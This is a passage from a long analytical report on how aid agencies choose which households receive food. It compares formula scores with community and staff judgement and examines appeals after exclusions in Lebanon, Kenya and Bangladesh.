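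UN agencies are also largely immune from national courts. A 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities bars lawsuits against the UN in national courts unless it waives its immunity, and bars governments from searching its premises or archives. This is meant to stop a host government from using its courts or police to control the UN's work, which matters when that government wants to decide who receives food. But it also prevents a refused family from asking a local judge to order WFP to reconsider, and a data protection authority from forcing WFP to hand over the formula. The convention requires the UN to provide other ways of settling private disputes, though a refusal of aid probably does not count as one.

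The UN's immunity does not cover everyone who works with it. Turkey's welfare offices are subject to Turkish law, and a charity that selects households for WFP usually has to obey the law of the country where it works. Donors can also set conditions through their grants. The EU, which paid for the Turkish programme, could require staff review in the projects it funds abroad, but it would also have to pay for aid to the households that reviewers restore to the programme.

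## How well people judge need, with and without a score

Restoring refused households costs money, and the spending is worthwhile only if reviewers can tell which of them are in need. Much of the evidence comes from programmes that let villagers or local leaders choose the recipients, because researchers have compared those choices with a proxy means test. Villagers know how a family lives, which a reviewer tries to learn from a visit, though they are not trained staff.

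### Villagers, committees and chiefs against the formula

Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, ran an experiment with Indonesia's statistics office in 640 small communities, averaging 54 households each. The programme made a one-time cash payment of about $3 and did not provide food aid. A lottery assigned 209 communities to a proxy means test with 49 indicators, 214 to a ranking by residents, and 217 to a hybrid of the two.

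For the ranking, a facilitator hung a string to show the order, with the poorest households at one end and the best-off at the other. He drew name cards in random order, and residents placed each household by comparing it with those already on the string. In the hybrid, residents ranked households the same way. Government enumerators then visited the lowest-ranked households, 1.5 times as many as there were places, and the formula determined which of them got a place.

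A separate firm had already measured what 5,753 of the households consumed. The formula missed 52 percent of those below a line of about $2 per person a day, residents missed 54 percent, and the hybrid missed 53 percent. These differences could be due to chance. However, residents gave more places to households above the line. The published rates imply an inclusion error of roughly 48 percent for residents and 41 percent for the formula. Most of the residents' extra mistakes involved households in the middle, and they found the very poorest about as well as the formula did.

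Niger's national cash programme, also not food aid, offered much more money: about $20 a month for two years. In *Efficiency, Legitimacy and Impacts of Targeting Methods*, Premand and Schnitzer (2018) randomly assigned 318 villages to one of three methods: a proxy means test, a formula for predicting the FCS, or selection by the community. Villages using community selection each chose three committees of five people: one of leaders, one of women who were not leaders, and one mixed. The committees ranked households separately, and the programme averaged their rankings. The programme had already used survey data to remove about 7 percent of households as too well off, so community selection also relied partly on a formula.

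Interviews with 3,479 households before the selection showed that those chosen by the proxy means test consumed 15 percent less per person than those chosen by the committees. But the methods did about equally well on assets, income and child malnutrition. None of the methods picked out the households with poor diets, which matters more for a food agency than the proxy means test's advantage on consumption. However, the interviews took place around the harvest, when few families go hungry.

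Only one of these studies covers real food aid. After a drought and a currency devaluation in 2012, Malawi's government gave out maize, beans and other food worth about $72 per recipient household, and left the choice of households mainly to hereditary village chiefs. *Decentralization and efficiency of subsidy targeting* (Basurto, Dupas and Robinson, 2020) compares the chiefs' choices with those a proxy means test would have made, using data from 1,559 households in 61 villages that the researchers had been surveying for another project. It counts as needy the households that spent the least per person on foods other than staples.

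The table gives the exclusion error in percent for the three programmes. In Niger, the number of households counted as needy equals the number the programme could serve, so the exclusion error equals the published inclusion error. The Malawi figures are approximate, calculated from village averages for the initial food vouchers.

| Programme | Who judged | People's error | Proxy means test's error | Lottery |
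|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, cash | Residents at a meeting | 54 | 52 | 70 |
| Niger, cash | Three committees | 42 | 39 | 57 |
| Malawi, food aid | Village chiefs | 49 | 41 | 52 |

By this measure the chiefs did barely better than a lottery, and the gap could be due to chance. But their mistakes were smaller than a lottery's, because they mostly confused households near the line. The formula also had an advantage in Malawi, since Basurto and colleagues had fitted it to the same households a year earlier. A formula fitted to a national survey, as a government's normally would be, would have missed about 47 percent, which is too close to the chiefs' result to tell which did better.

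People had no clear advantage over the formula in any of the three programmes. On this evidence, an agency that replaced its score with local judgement would probably make slightly more mistakes, at least when measured against a consumption survey.

### Who is poor when the aid arrives

All three comparisons measured need at about the time of selection, but aid often starts months later and continues for a year or more. Hillebrecht, Klonner and Pacere (2020), in *Dynamic Properties of Poverty Targeting*, followed households in Burkina Faso for longer. In 2007, villages and urban neighbourhoods around the town of Nouna chose the poorest 30 percent of their households for half-price health insurance, not food aid. Each community elected three people who knew it well, who sorted the households separately before agreeing on a list.

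Hillebrecht and colleagues determined which households a proxy means test with 15 traits would have selected, then compared those selections and the communities' own with consumption surveys of up to 675 households. In 2007, the test's error rate was 4.7 percentage points lower than the communities'. This advantage had disappeared by 2008, mainly because different households were poor. More than half of the poorest 30 percent in 2007 were no longer in that group a year later.

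The working paper reports that the communities were doing better than the formula after 12 months, although the evidence was borderline. The published version, *The dynamics of poverty targeting* (2023), more cautiously reports that the two performed equally well after 12 and 30 months. The formula's early lead may have been overstated, because the researchers fitted and tested it on the same 2007 survey. The insurance discount was worth too little to lift many families out of poverty, so it probably did not distort the later results.

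The communities seem to have used information that predicts how a family will do the following year. They gave weight to possessions that can be moved or sold, which proxy means tests often leave out. Their choices improved predictions of poverty in 2008 after the researchers accounted for 26 recorded traits, but added nothing to predictions for 2007. A reviewer who asks only about the past month could easily miss what these neighbours noticed.

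### Disagreeing with the survey without being wrong

Suppose a widow and a married couple each spend $50 per person a month. The widow has just sold her last goat to buy food, while the couple both have work. A consumption survey ranks the two households equally. If the widow's neighbours judge her to be needier, researchers using the survey may count that as an error, but the neighbours may be considering how she will live once the money from the goat runs out.

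At meetings in Indonesia, residents ranked households headed by a widow about 11 percentile points poorer than other households with the same consumption. They ranked large households as better off than small ones with the same consumption per person, presumably because a big family can share a stove and a roof. They also treated relatives of local leaders as less poor, perhaps because such families can get help in a bad month.

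People who ranked their neighbours in private interviews placed households with a sick or disabled member about 4 percentile points lower than other households with the same consumption. Public meetings made no clear adjustment for illness or disability. People may not know about a neighbour's illness or may not want to discuss it publicly, so a private conversation with a trained reviewer could bring out information that a meeting does not.

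Alatas and colleagues also checked whether residents were simply badly informed. Residents' private rankings tracked actual consumption even among households with the same traits in the formula, so neighbours had information that the formula missed. The lists from the meetings also matched households' ratings of their own poverty better than the formula's lists did, with a correlation of about 0.45 compared with 0.34.

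Evidence from Niger gives less support to the idea that communities have their own concept of poverty. Villagers there placed 62 percent of the households chosen by the committees, and 59 percent of those chosen by the proxy means test, in the poorest 43 percent of their village. There may be less disagreement about who is poor where most families are similarly poor.

In Malawi, chiefs were 8 percentage points more likely to give food to households that had been through a drought or flood in the past three months than to similar households that had not. The proxy means test would have favoured these households by about 3 points, a difference that could be due to chance. In Niger, the formula was also somewhat more likely than the committees to exclude families that had suffered several shocks. The differences are modest, but they fit the claim that people notice sudden losses that a formula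 misses.

Chiefs can also choose recipients for reasons unrelated to hunger. When they gave out subsidised fertiliser and seed, they favoured farmers who would gain the most from them, which may have suited villages where people share their harvests. Giving out food aid the same way could exclude people too ill to farm.

### What people think of the result

Residents in Indonesia preferred choosing recipients themselves. Complaint boxes received an average of 0.6 complaints in communities that ranked households themselves and 1.7 in those that used the formula. Among local leaders, 94 percent considered the residents' method appropriate, compared with 57 percent for the formula and 76 percent for the hybrid. Villagers were no happier with the hybrid than with the formula, perhaps because enumerators could overrule their decisions.

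Alatas and colleagues limited half of the meetings to a handful of invited local leaders, and people were just as satisfied with those, so satisfaction did not depend on attending. The residents' method was also cheaper. It cost $110 per community, including the value of people's time, compared with $153 for the formula and $213 for the hybrid.

The results from Niger suggest the opposite. Satisfaction was high under every method, but people who had not been selected were more likely to want a formula used again than to want the committees used again. In the published version of the study, *Efficiency, Legitimacy, and Impacts of Targeting Methods* (2021), Premand and Schnitzer suggest that manipulation and gaps in the committees' knowledge could explain this. The size of the payments may also matter, because people who miss out on a one-off $3 have less reason to object to the process than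 families in Niger, who missed out on about $480.

The views that matter for staff review are those of refused households, who may well trust a formula more than a committee of neighbours who kept places in the programme for themselves. An agency should not assume that involving people makes a refusal more acceptable.

### Favouritism and capture

Nearly half of the people interviewed in Niger thought committee members might try to benefit themselves, and two of the three committees did favor their own members. At the same level of need, members of the leaders' committee and the mixed committee were 14 to 20 percentage points more likely than other households to get a place under their own committee's ranking. The women's committee showed no clear bias. Averaging the three rankings cut the members' advantage to about 8 points.

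Averaging also helped households that few people knew. A single committee was much more likely to leave out these households by mistake than better-known ones, but the combined ranking was not. An agency could have two or three people judge a case separately and average their judgments, though that multiplies the cost of a review.

In Malawi, chiefs' relatives were 12 percentage points more likely to receive food than similar households. This was unfair to equally hungry families without that connection, but it reduced accuracy less than it might have because the chiefs' relatives were slightly poorer than other villagers.

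The Indonesian experiment found no elite capture. Local leaders and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to get the money when residents decided than under the formula, and meetings restricted to leaders were as accurate as open ones. But the payment was only $3, and few leaders would risk their reputation for that. Alatas and colleagues warn that people might learn to manipulate the process over time.

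In Somalia, a 2023 United Nations report drew attention to powerful people taking aid from recipients after its distribution. WFP responded in 2024 by piloting two ways of selecting people for cash and vouchers, one in the city of Baidoa and the other in the town of Dolow. It wanted to find out how far better selection could reduce such diversion and capture by local elites. *Enhancing targeting approaches to strengthen integrity* (2025), an independent study of the pilots by the London research institute ODI, describes diversion as a systemic problem of power and politics, but most of the reforms have been technical.

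A serious objection to relying on better selection is that if a camp manager demands a share from everyone on the list, an accurate list only changes whose food he takes. The pilots were also a weak comparison of the two methods, because each method was used in a different place and conditions in the two places differ.

The World Food Programme has since expanded selection by vulnerability in Somalia, along with biometric checks and the registration of whole households. Biometric checks can stop someone from collecting twice or in another person's name, but they can't show whether a family is hungrier than the one next door or whether it keeps the food it collects.

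Somalia also has a national cash programme for families with young children, which is not food aid. Development Pathways' *Targeting Evaluation of the Somalia Shock-Responsive Safety Net for Human Capital Project* drew on more than 3,000 household surveys, including people who received nothing, and 93 interviews with community leaders. It concluded that the programme succeeded in reaching many vulnerable households. This suggests that selection can reach people in need even where capture is a serious problem, though it may still miss many others.

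### How much a second opinion can add

A reviewer does not have to beat the formula to be useful. It is enough to know something relevant that the formula does not. Let R² be the formula's accuracy, and let r be the correlation between the reviewer's judgement and true welfare among households with the same score. If the agency combines the two in the best possible way, the accuracy becomes:

Combined R² = R² + (1 − R²) × r²

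The next table applies this to the earlier example of 500 needy households and 500 places, under the same bell-curve assumptions. The values of r are invented.

| | Needy households missed, R² = 0.56 | Needy households missed, R² = 0.13 |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 115 | 191 |
| With a weak judgement (r = 0.3) | 109 | 175 |
| With a strong judgement (r = 0.6) | 89 | 134 |

Human judgement helps more where the formula is weak, as it was for the FCS in Lebanon. A weak judgement barely improves a good formula and may not justify the cost of a visit. To get the gains, the agency must also give each judgement the right weight. A reviewer who can simply accept or reject the score may give it far too much weight or far too little.

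The Indonesian hybrid did not test this kind of combination, because it applied the formula last, whereas staff review comes after the formula. Alatas and colleagues suggest trying a similar approach, in which the formula produces the list and the community then adds some very poor households. This is promising because residents in the researchers' experiment were good at recognising extreme poverty, but the experiment did not test the approach itself.

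### When the list or the score comes first

People may judge need differently once they have seen a proposed answer. In Premand and Schnitzer's study in Niger, residents of every village met to check the finished list of recipients, whatever method had produced it, and approved more than 99 percent of the names. Yet by the study's own measure, about 39 percent of the households chosen by the proxy means test were not among the neediest. The researchers report that villagers tended to avoid disagreeing with a list once somebody had presented it. This matters for WFP because its evaluators found that government registries often need this sort of community-based verification before WFP can use them.

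Automation bias is researchers' term for the habit of accepting computer scores that are wrong. The opposite risk is selective override, in which officials reject the score in some cases but choose those cases badly. For example, a reviewer who restores families that plead well and ignores quiet ones can make the list worse while appearing to judge carefully.

Most research on officials who see a score comes from courts and child protection, not aid. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff in a Pennsylvania county who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had given some cases the wrong risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. This is good evidence that automation bias is not inevitable.

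Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied were less accurate than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to the most striking facts of a case. An average for all reviewers would hide such differences, so a food aid agency would need to check each reviewer's record.

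Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Combinations tended to help where people alone were more accurate than the AI. For food aid, this suggests sending reviewers the cases where they judge need better than the score does, such as those involving recent shocks or medical costs, and leaving the score unchanged elsewhere. The experiments covered many kinds of tasks and AI systems, and most of the systems were older than today's models, so the average is only a rough guide.

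Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial in which American child-protection workers could see a risk score for some cases and not for others. Fewer children went to hospital with injuries when the workers had the score. This supports giving information to trained people, but the workers were deciding whom to investigate, not whether to overturn a formula's refusals.

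### Green's objection to human oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that direct officials to supervise algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies do harm because a government can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, then blame that person when something goes wrong. He proposes that an agency justify using the algorithm at all, and present evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public decides whether to approve the system.

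The Pennsylvania staff and the best tenth of the bail judges show that some people can correct a score, so Green's view of human ability is probably too pessimistic as a general rule. His demand for evidence is harder to dispute. If an aid agency promises staff review but doesn't measure whether reviewers find hungry families, it is asking refused households to trust an untested safeguard.

The favourable results from child protection may not carry over to aid. Child-protection staff can read the details of the allegation and look up a family's history, so they have a chance to notice when a score makes no sense. An aid reviewer who sees only the census answers has no such information to check the score against, and even Turkey's home visits allowed only about half an hour per family.

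Aid reviewers also have less chance to learn from their mistakes. Agencies seldom return to the households they refused, so a reviewer who wrongly upholds a refusal may never find out. Tiredness could affect anyone working through a long queue. In Indonesia, residents made fewer mistakes with the first households they ranked than with those in the second half of the meeting. In Niger, the fatigue effect was weaker and could have been due to chance.

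### The missing experiment

None of these studies sent trained staff to a random sample of households that a formula had refused and independently measured which ones were in need. WFP's trial in Lebanon assigned households at random, but Baliki and colleagues compared four scoring methods and did not test staff review. Turkey's monitors checked social workers' decisions without assigning the visits at random.

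Such an experiment would have to separate the effect of reviewers' judgement from the effect of adding places. An agency could divide its refused households into two groups by lottery. In one group, reviewers would choose which households to restore. In the other, the same number of places would go to the households next in the ranking. Separate interviewers who did not know the decisions would measure diet, spending and unmet medical needs in both groups before any new aid arrived.

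The sample need not be large. In the earlier example, 64 percent of the households that reviewers restored were in need, compared with 44 percent of those next in the ranking. About 95 restored households in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that big. If the reviewers' advantage were only half as large, each group would need about 390. Both figures would be higher if a few reviewers handled most of the cases, because their individual habits would affect the result.

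Testing whether review improves diets would take many more people than studying who gets chosen. If households' FCS typically varies by about 17 points, detecting a change as small as the 1.5 points that Lebanese families lost would take around 2,000 households with aid and another 2,000 without. An agency could reasonably start with the smaller study.

The agency could hide the score from half of the reviewers until they had written down their own view. Comparing how many of the needy households each half found would show whether seeing the score first helps or hinders reviewers. When an agency has too few staff to visit everyone it has refused, choosing the visits by lottery is at least as fair as visiting whoever complains the loudest.

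## What happens when excluded households appeal

Agencies seldom reconsider a household they have refused unless it asks them to. Lebanon has an unusually full record of what happens when households appeal. Researchers who compared four selection methods for WFP's food parcels there also had the appeal data for every household that lost its parcels in January 2024.

### From text message to decision in Lebanon

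WFP's Lebanon office sent every household its result by text message in December 2023. Baliki and colleagues write that the message gave limited funding as the reason for ending aid, but the text they print does not mention money. In that text, WFP told families that it had used 2023 data to prioritize those in dire need, and that "after careful consideration, your family did not qualify for assistance in 2024".

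A family told that it did not qualify can reasonably conclude that WFP thinks it has enough to eat, and it will want to dispute that. If it is told instead that the money has run out, it knows that proving its poverty on appeal may not be enough.

According to the message, families could appeal by phoning a call centre or, if they could not phone, by filling in an online form before 15 February. The message did not include how WFP had scored them, which answers it had on file or how close they were to the cutoff. The 960 households with six months' notice received even less information, since their texts gave the call centre's number for "more information" but did not mention appeals.

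More than half of the other excluded households appealed, and very few succeeded. The household numbers for appeals in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Stage | Share | Households |
|---|---|---|
| Lost their parcels in January 2024 | – | 32,361 |
| Appealed | 52% of those excluded | About 16,800 |
| Succeeded by June 2024 | Under 1% of appeals | Fewer than 170 |
| Succeeded after July 2024 | Another 2% of appeals | About 340 |

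At most about 500 households, or 3 percent of those that appealed, got their parcels back, and most of these had gone more than six months without them. After the war escalated that autumn, most of the excluded households received WFP's emergency cash without having to appeal.

### Why so few appeals succeeded

Given the error rate of its own formulas, WFP had probably wrongly excluded many more of these families than won their appeals. By the earlier estimate, the spending test would miss about 26 percent of needy households. In Lebanon that comes to roughly 6,500 households, or one in five of those excluded. If needy families appealed as often as others did, about 3,300 of the appeals came from households that WFP would have kept had it known their true spending. The number of successful appeals was less than a sixth of that.

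Staff may also have relied on the same scores again. Baliki and colleagues write only that the office "reviewed the case" to decide whether a household should be reassessed and readmitted. This suggests that someone first chose which appeals deserved a new assessment, but it doesn't show whether anyone visited or phoned the family or only reopened the file. Reopening the file could help the household only if an answer in it was wrong or had changed.

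Visiting everyone who appealed would have been a large but possible job. At the pace Turkish social workers described, a team of 20 could have made 16,800 visits in two to three months. At $25 per visit, the figure Altındağ and colleagues used, the visits would have cost about $420,000. The parcels for the households WFP kept were worth around $19 million a year, if the average household received two a month.

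A third explanation is that WFP had no places left, because it had fixed the list at 25,160 households before the first appeal arrived. Most of the successful appeals came after July, when the 960 households with longer notice had stopped receiving parcels and WFP was reviewing the remaining fifth of its caseload. Both changes could have freed places. The trial may also have discouraged early readmissions, since each one blurred the comparison between households that kept their parcels and those that lost them. Baliki and colleagues do not suggest either explanation.

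A shortage of places probably explains much of the low success rate, and a narrow review may explain some of the rest. The published figures do not distinguish families that WFP found to be hungry but could not afford to help from families it found to be managing, so they cannot show how much each cause contributes. An agency could fix this by recording "valid but unfunded" as a separate outcome.

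### How much an appeal reveals

The appeal rate was 50 percent among households that none of the four methods would have kept, and 62 percent among those that WFP dropped even though three of the methods would have kept them. Baliki and colleagues take this as a sign that needier households appeal more often. They are probably right, but an appeal is still weak evidence that a particular household is in need.

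In the earlier example, where 115 of 500 excluded households were wrongly refused, an appeal is only a weak sign of need. If 62 percent of the needy households and 50 percent of the others appeal, about 27 percent of those appealing will have been wrongly refused, compared with 23 percent of all excluded households.

| | In need | Not in need | Share in need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | 71 | 193 | 27% |
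| Do not appeal | 44 | 192 | 19% |
| All excluded households | 115 | 385 | 23% |

A reviewer who knows only that a household appealed should raise the estimated chance that it is in need from 23 to 27 percent. The reviewer could learn much more from what the family says in its appeal, provided that someone asks for its account.

Appeals also depend on how much a family stands to lose. A family of six lost three parcels a month, worth about $96, while a couple lost one. Of the households that the expert scorecard excluded, 56 percent appealed, compared with 50 percent of those that the spending test excluded. Baliki and colleagues conclude that the scorecard made more mistakes, and they ruled out differences between men and women in how readily they appeal. But the scorecard also tended to exclude larger families, which could explain part of the difference because those families had more parcels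 to win back.

Households that do not appeal are a bigger problem. Even in the group that three methods would have kept, 38 percent did not appeal. The records do not include their reasons. Some families may have changed their phone number or been unable to read the message, and others may have thought an appeal was pointless.

Disabled people may find it especially hard to complain. In Kenya, fewer than 1 percent of the 19,654 cases in WFP's feedback system in 2025 came from people with disabilities, according to WFP's *Kenya Annual Country Report 2025*. A low share is partly to be expected, because WFP counts only 1.3 percent of the people it assists there as disabled, but that count is probably far too low. In WFP's monitoring, 69 percent of disabled respondents knew how to contact the agency, compared with 79 percent of all respondents.

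An agency therefore cannot judge its exclusion error from appeals alone, and it should not wait for an appeal when it already has reason to doubt an exclusion. In Lebanon, the evaluation team had identified the excluded households that three of the four methods would have kept. WFP could have sent staff to those households first, whether or not they had complained.

### Budgets fixed before the appeals arrive

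Offices find it hard to act on a valid appeal, according to the strategic evaluation that WFP presented to its board in February. An office often fixes the number of people it will assist while it is still choosing areas, and it has bought the food or arranged the cash before any household learns that it has been left out. By then, according to the evaluation, "incentives are stacked against revising it".

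The evaluators recommended that WFP require its offices to turn complaint channels into working appeals processes, with some flexibility to change the lists, by December 2026. In WFP's *Management response to the recommendations from the summary report* (2026), managers agreed only in part. They argued that a complaint channel can receive an appeal and pass it to the staff responsible for selection, but cannot itself make room on a list. This is true, but the evaluators had also asked for flexibility to change the lists.

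Managers promised that WFP would produce guidance on handling appeals by June 2026, including a template procedure for country offices. WFP also planned to advise offices on leaving enough flexibility in their plans for appeals that succeed. The template is the easier part because it costs almost nothing, while every place requires food. In Lebanon, giving parcels to the estimated 3,300 needy households that appealed would have taken 13 percent of all places.

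An office could reserve a share of places when it draws up the list, then give any left over after appeals to the next households in the ranking. Those households would wait a few months for food, which would harm them if they are hungry, but the office would have places for households with valid appeals.

In a technical brief on appeals, WFP and UNHCR state that households should be able to have their category reviewed if they disagree with it, whether they receive less aid than others or none. The brief draws on joint appeals processes that the two agencies' targeting hub supported in several countries, including Uganda. WFP is phasing out the hub.

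### Kenya's four categories

Kenya introduced tiers on a large scale in 2025. More than 700,000 refugees live in the Kakuma and Dadaab camps and the Kalobeyei settlement, and until August that year they all received the same ration. By June, funding cuts had reduced it to 32 percent of a minimum food basket, the lowest ever in Kenya's refugee operation. The government's refugee department, WFP and UNHCR then sorted households into four categories.

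The sorting relied on household data in the national social registry. UNHCR's *Annual Results Report 2025 Kenya* (2026) calls this approach evidence-based but acknowledges that poverty among refugees was hard to measure without individual socio-economic surveys.

At first only the two neediest categories received food. Refugee Law Initiative's *Rethinking Refugee Differentiated Assistance Model* (2025), by a refugee researcher who lives in Kakuma, explains that the other two were to get different kinds of support. The table shows rations as a share of the minimum. The August figures, for Kakuma, come from allAfrica's *Why It's a Bad Idea to Triage Refugee Food Aid*, by Madison Bakewell, Vittorio Bruni and Olivier Sterck.

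| Category | August 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: highly vulnerable | 40% | 60% |
| 2: limited capacity to meet basic needs | 20% | 40% |
| 3: partly self-reliant | None | 20% |
| 4 | None | None |

Tensions rose so high that WFP had to suspend distributions. The agency blames misinformation, political interference and uncertainty about rations. Refugees also objected to the categories themselves, and some of their complaints involved facts anyone could check. James Ayuen, a blind community leader in Kalobeyei, had helped explain the new system to his neighbours, using himself as an example of someone who belonged in category 1. He told Daily Nation that he ended up in category 3 (*Facing tough choices, some refugees at Kakuma opt back home*).

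Dominic Longolol worked for the Kenya Red Cross as an interpreter until he lost his job to budget cuts. He told the German aid organisation Welthungerhilfe that his family no longer received any food aid. If the registry still listed his old job, it wrongly showed that his household had a wage earner, an error that a phone call could have cleared up.

In Daily Nation's *Refugees in Kakuma document hunger, survival as aid cuts bite*, Jemo Emot, an activist who films life in the camps, says that many households were in the wrong category. A few accounts cannot show how common such errors were, but other figures suggest they were frequent at first. Bakewell, Bruni and Sterck report that about a third of Kakuma's refugees lost their food aid. A summary of their article by Oxford University's Refugee Studies Centre puts the number in the tens of thousands. WFP's monitoring found that 82 percent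 of refugee households depended entirely on humanitarian aid. If both figures apply to Kakuma in the same months, at least 15 percent of its refugees lost their food aid despite having no other support.

WFP, UNHCR and the refugee department set up a joint system for complaints about the categories, and the two UN agencies trained 102 people from the department and its partners to run it. The system received more than 12,000 complaints, or about one for every 12 households if households average five people. That is far below Lebanon's rate, but in Lebanon only households that had lost all their aid could appeal, while the households in the Kenyan calculation include many that were content with their category.

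WFP does not state in its account of this system how many complaints led to a new category. It does report that, with its help, the refugee department removed 28,000 inaccurate records, such as duplicate registrations. It also reports closing 99 percent of the cases in its own feedback system, but closing a case may only mean that somebody explained the refusal.

The largest correction came from new donations, which allowed WFP to raise rations later in the year and give category 3 some food again. By December, about 642,500 people were receiving food, compared with 720,000 before the change. The donations helped everyone in Ayuen's category, whether or not they had been classified correctly.

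Bakewell, Bruni and Sterck argue that Kakuma should not have tiers, because a mistake can leave a needy family with nothing, and preventing this requires paying for constant data collection, checks and appeals. Under equal rations, they write, a mistake means only that a slightly better-off family gets more than it needs, and such families usually share with their neighbours.

The argument is strong where almost everyone is poor. UNHCR cites a 2024 study that found severe poverty, measured across several kinds of deprivation, in 84 to 87 percent of refugee households in the three locations. But under equal rations, families with no other resources had received only a third of a food basket. Tiers would be easier to defend if a family placed in the wrong category could get it changed within weeks, but the published figures do not show that it can.

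### What an appeal could change in Bangladesh

Every household in the Rohingya camps still gets some aid, which makes mistakes less harmful and cheaper to correct. Moving a family of five from the $7 tier to the $12 tier costs $25 a month, while restoring a full ration to a family of five that had been cut off would cost $60. WFP and UNHCR's advice on appeals applies here too, since it covers households that receive less aid as well as those that receive none.

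An individual appeal could correct a family's record, for example by adding a disabled member or removing a son who has left. It could not resolve the refugees' main objection, that a healthy man earns little when the law forbids him to work. That objection is to the rule itself, so a reviewer who applies the rule correctly has to reject it. The refugees' collective protest in early April, when fewer of them collected their rations, did not change the tiers either.

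To answer objections to its criteria, an agency needs someone with the authority to change them and a way to notice when many households appeal for the same reason. If hundreds of families report that the man in the household has found no work, the agency has evidence of a problem with its rule that a single case would not prove.

### Whether to keep the criteria secret

Agencies often keep their criteria vague because they fear that people will adjust their answers. The fear has some basis, since people in Kenya have put off roof repairs and people in Jordan have hidden their cars to qualify for cash.

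But the Jordanian villagers did this while the agency kept its weights secret. Secrecy can also lead people to guess wrong and, for instance, sell something useful that never affected their score.

Secrecy about selection also does harm. De Soye and Saghir, whose Lebanese focus groups attributed selection to luck, link the lack of explanation to mistrust and misinformation. WFP's evaluators found that people elsewhere generally supported the aim of helping the most vulnerable, but often did not understand how the selection worked and doubted that it was fair. WFP still restricts this information in several places, and the evaluators concluded that doing so damages relations within communities.

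Explaining decisions may not fully restore trust. In Lebanon, trust in aid agencies fell among households that lost their parcels, which one might expect even if WFP had explained the decision well. All the households that lost parcels in January got the same brief text, so the trial cannot show how much a fuller one would have helped.

The evaluators also recommended that WFP require offices to share their criteria and reasons with the people affected. Managers agreed in full, with a deadline of December 2026, but in February they listed the work as not started. Publicity alone will probably not be enough. In Kenya, WFP and its partners explained the categories through town halls, radio, text messages and drama, but only half of the people surveyed in WFP's monitoring felt adequately informed about its programmes. Respondents cited language barriers and low literacy.

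Most of this publicity explains a system in general, but a household that wants to appeal needs to know about its own case. Telling a family what its record contains is also less risky than publishing every weight before a survey, because the family has already given its answers and can use the information to manipulate only the next round. The risk is smallest for traits that staff can check, such as age or a visible disability, and greatest for facts only the family knows, such as what it ate last week. An agency could disclose the checkable traits freely and avoid relying heavily on the others.

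### What a refused household needs to know

In the invented spending formula from earlier, a family with three children and no car has predicted spending of $69 per person, while the same family with a car has predicted spending of $85. If the cutoff is $71 and an interviewer wrongly records that the family owns a car, that error alone excludes them. The family could discover the mistake if the message they received included the line "car: yes", but not if it said only that they "did not qualify".

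The agency can also calculate which answers mattered most. For each trait, the effect on household i's score, compared with an average household, is:

Effect of trait k = βₖ × (xᵢₖ − average of xₖ)

If half of all households own a car and the weight on a car is 0.20, owning one adds 0.20 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.10 to the score, which raises predicted spending by about 10 percent. WFP's spending model for Lebanon used 93 predictors, too many to explain in a message, but an agency could list the three or four with the largest effects. The next table compares what a household needs to know with what the Lebanese text contained.

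| What the household needs to know | In the Lebanese text? | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it failed the criteria or the money ran out | Only that it "did not qualify" | Shows whether new facts could change the result |
| The answers on its record | No | Lets it correct a mistake or report a change |
| Which answers counted most, and how far it was from the cutoff | No | Shows which evidence is worth finding |
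| What proof staff will accept | No | Prevents a search for papers that nobody requires |
| Where to appeal, and by when | Yes, with a closing date for the online form | Lets it apply in time |
| Who will decide, and how soon | No | Tells it how long it may have to manage alone |
| Whether any places remain | No | Prevents false hope |

Households that lose their appeals also need to be told why. If staff accept that a family is in need but have no place for it, they should tell the family and keep the case on file. The family then does not have to prove its poverty again when money arrives, and the agency can show donors how many hungry people it knows about but is not feeding.

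None of this fits in a text message, and many families could not read a long letter. But about 16,800 households in Lebanon contacted WFP to appeal, many presumably by phone. The person who took the call could have read the family its answers from the 2023 census and asked whether they were still true.
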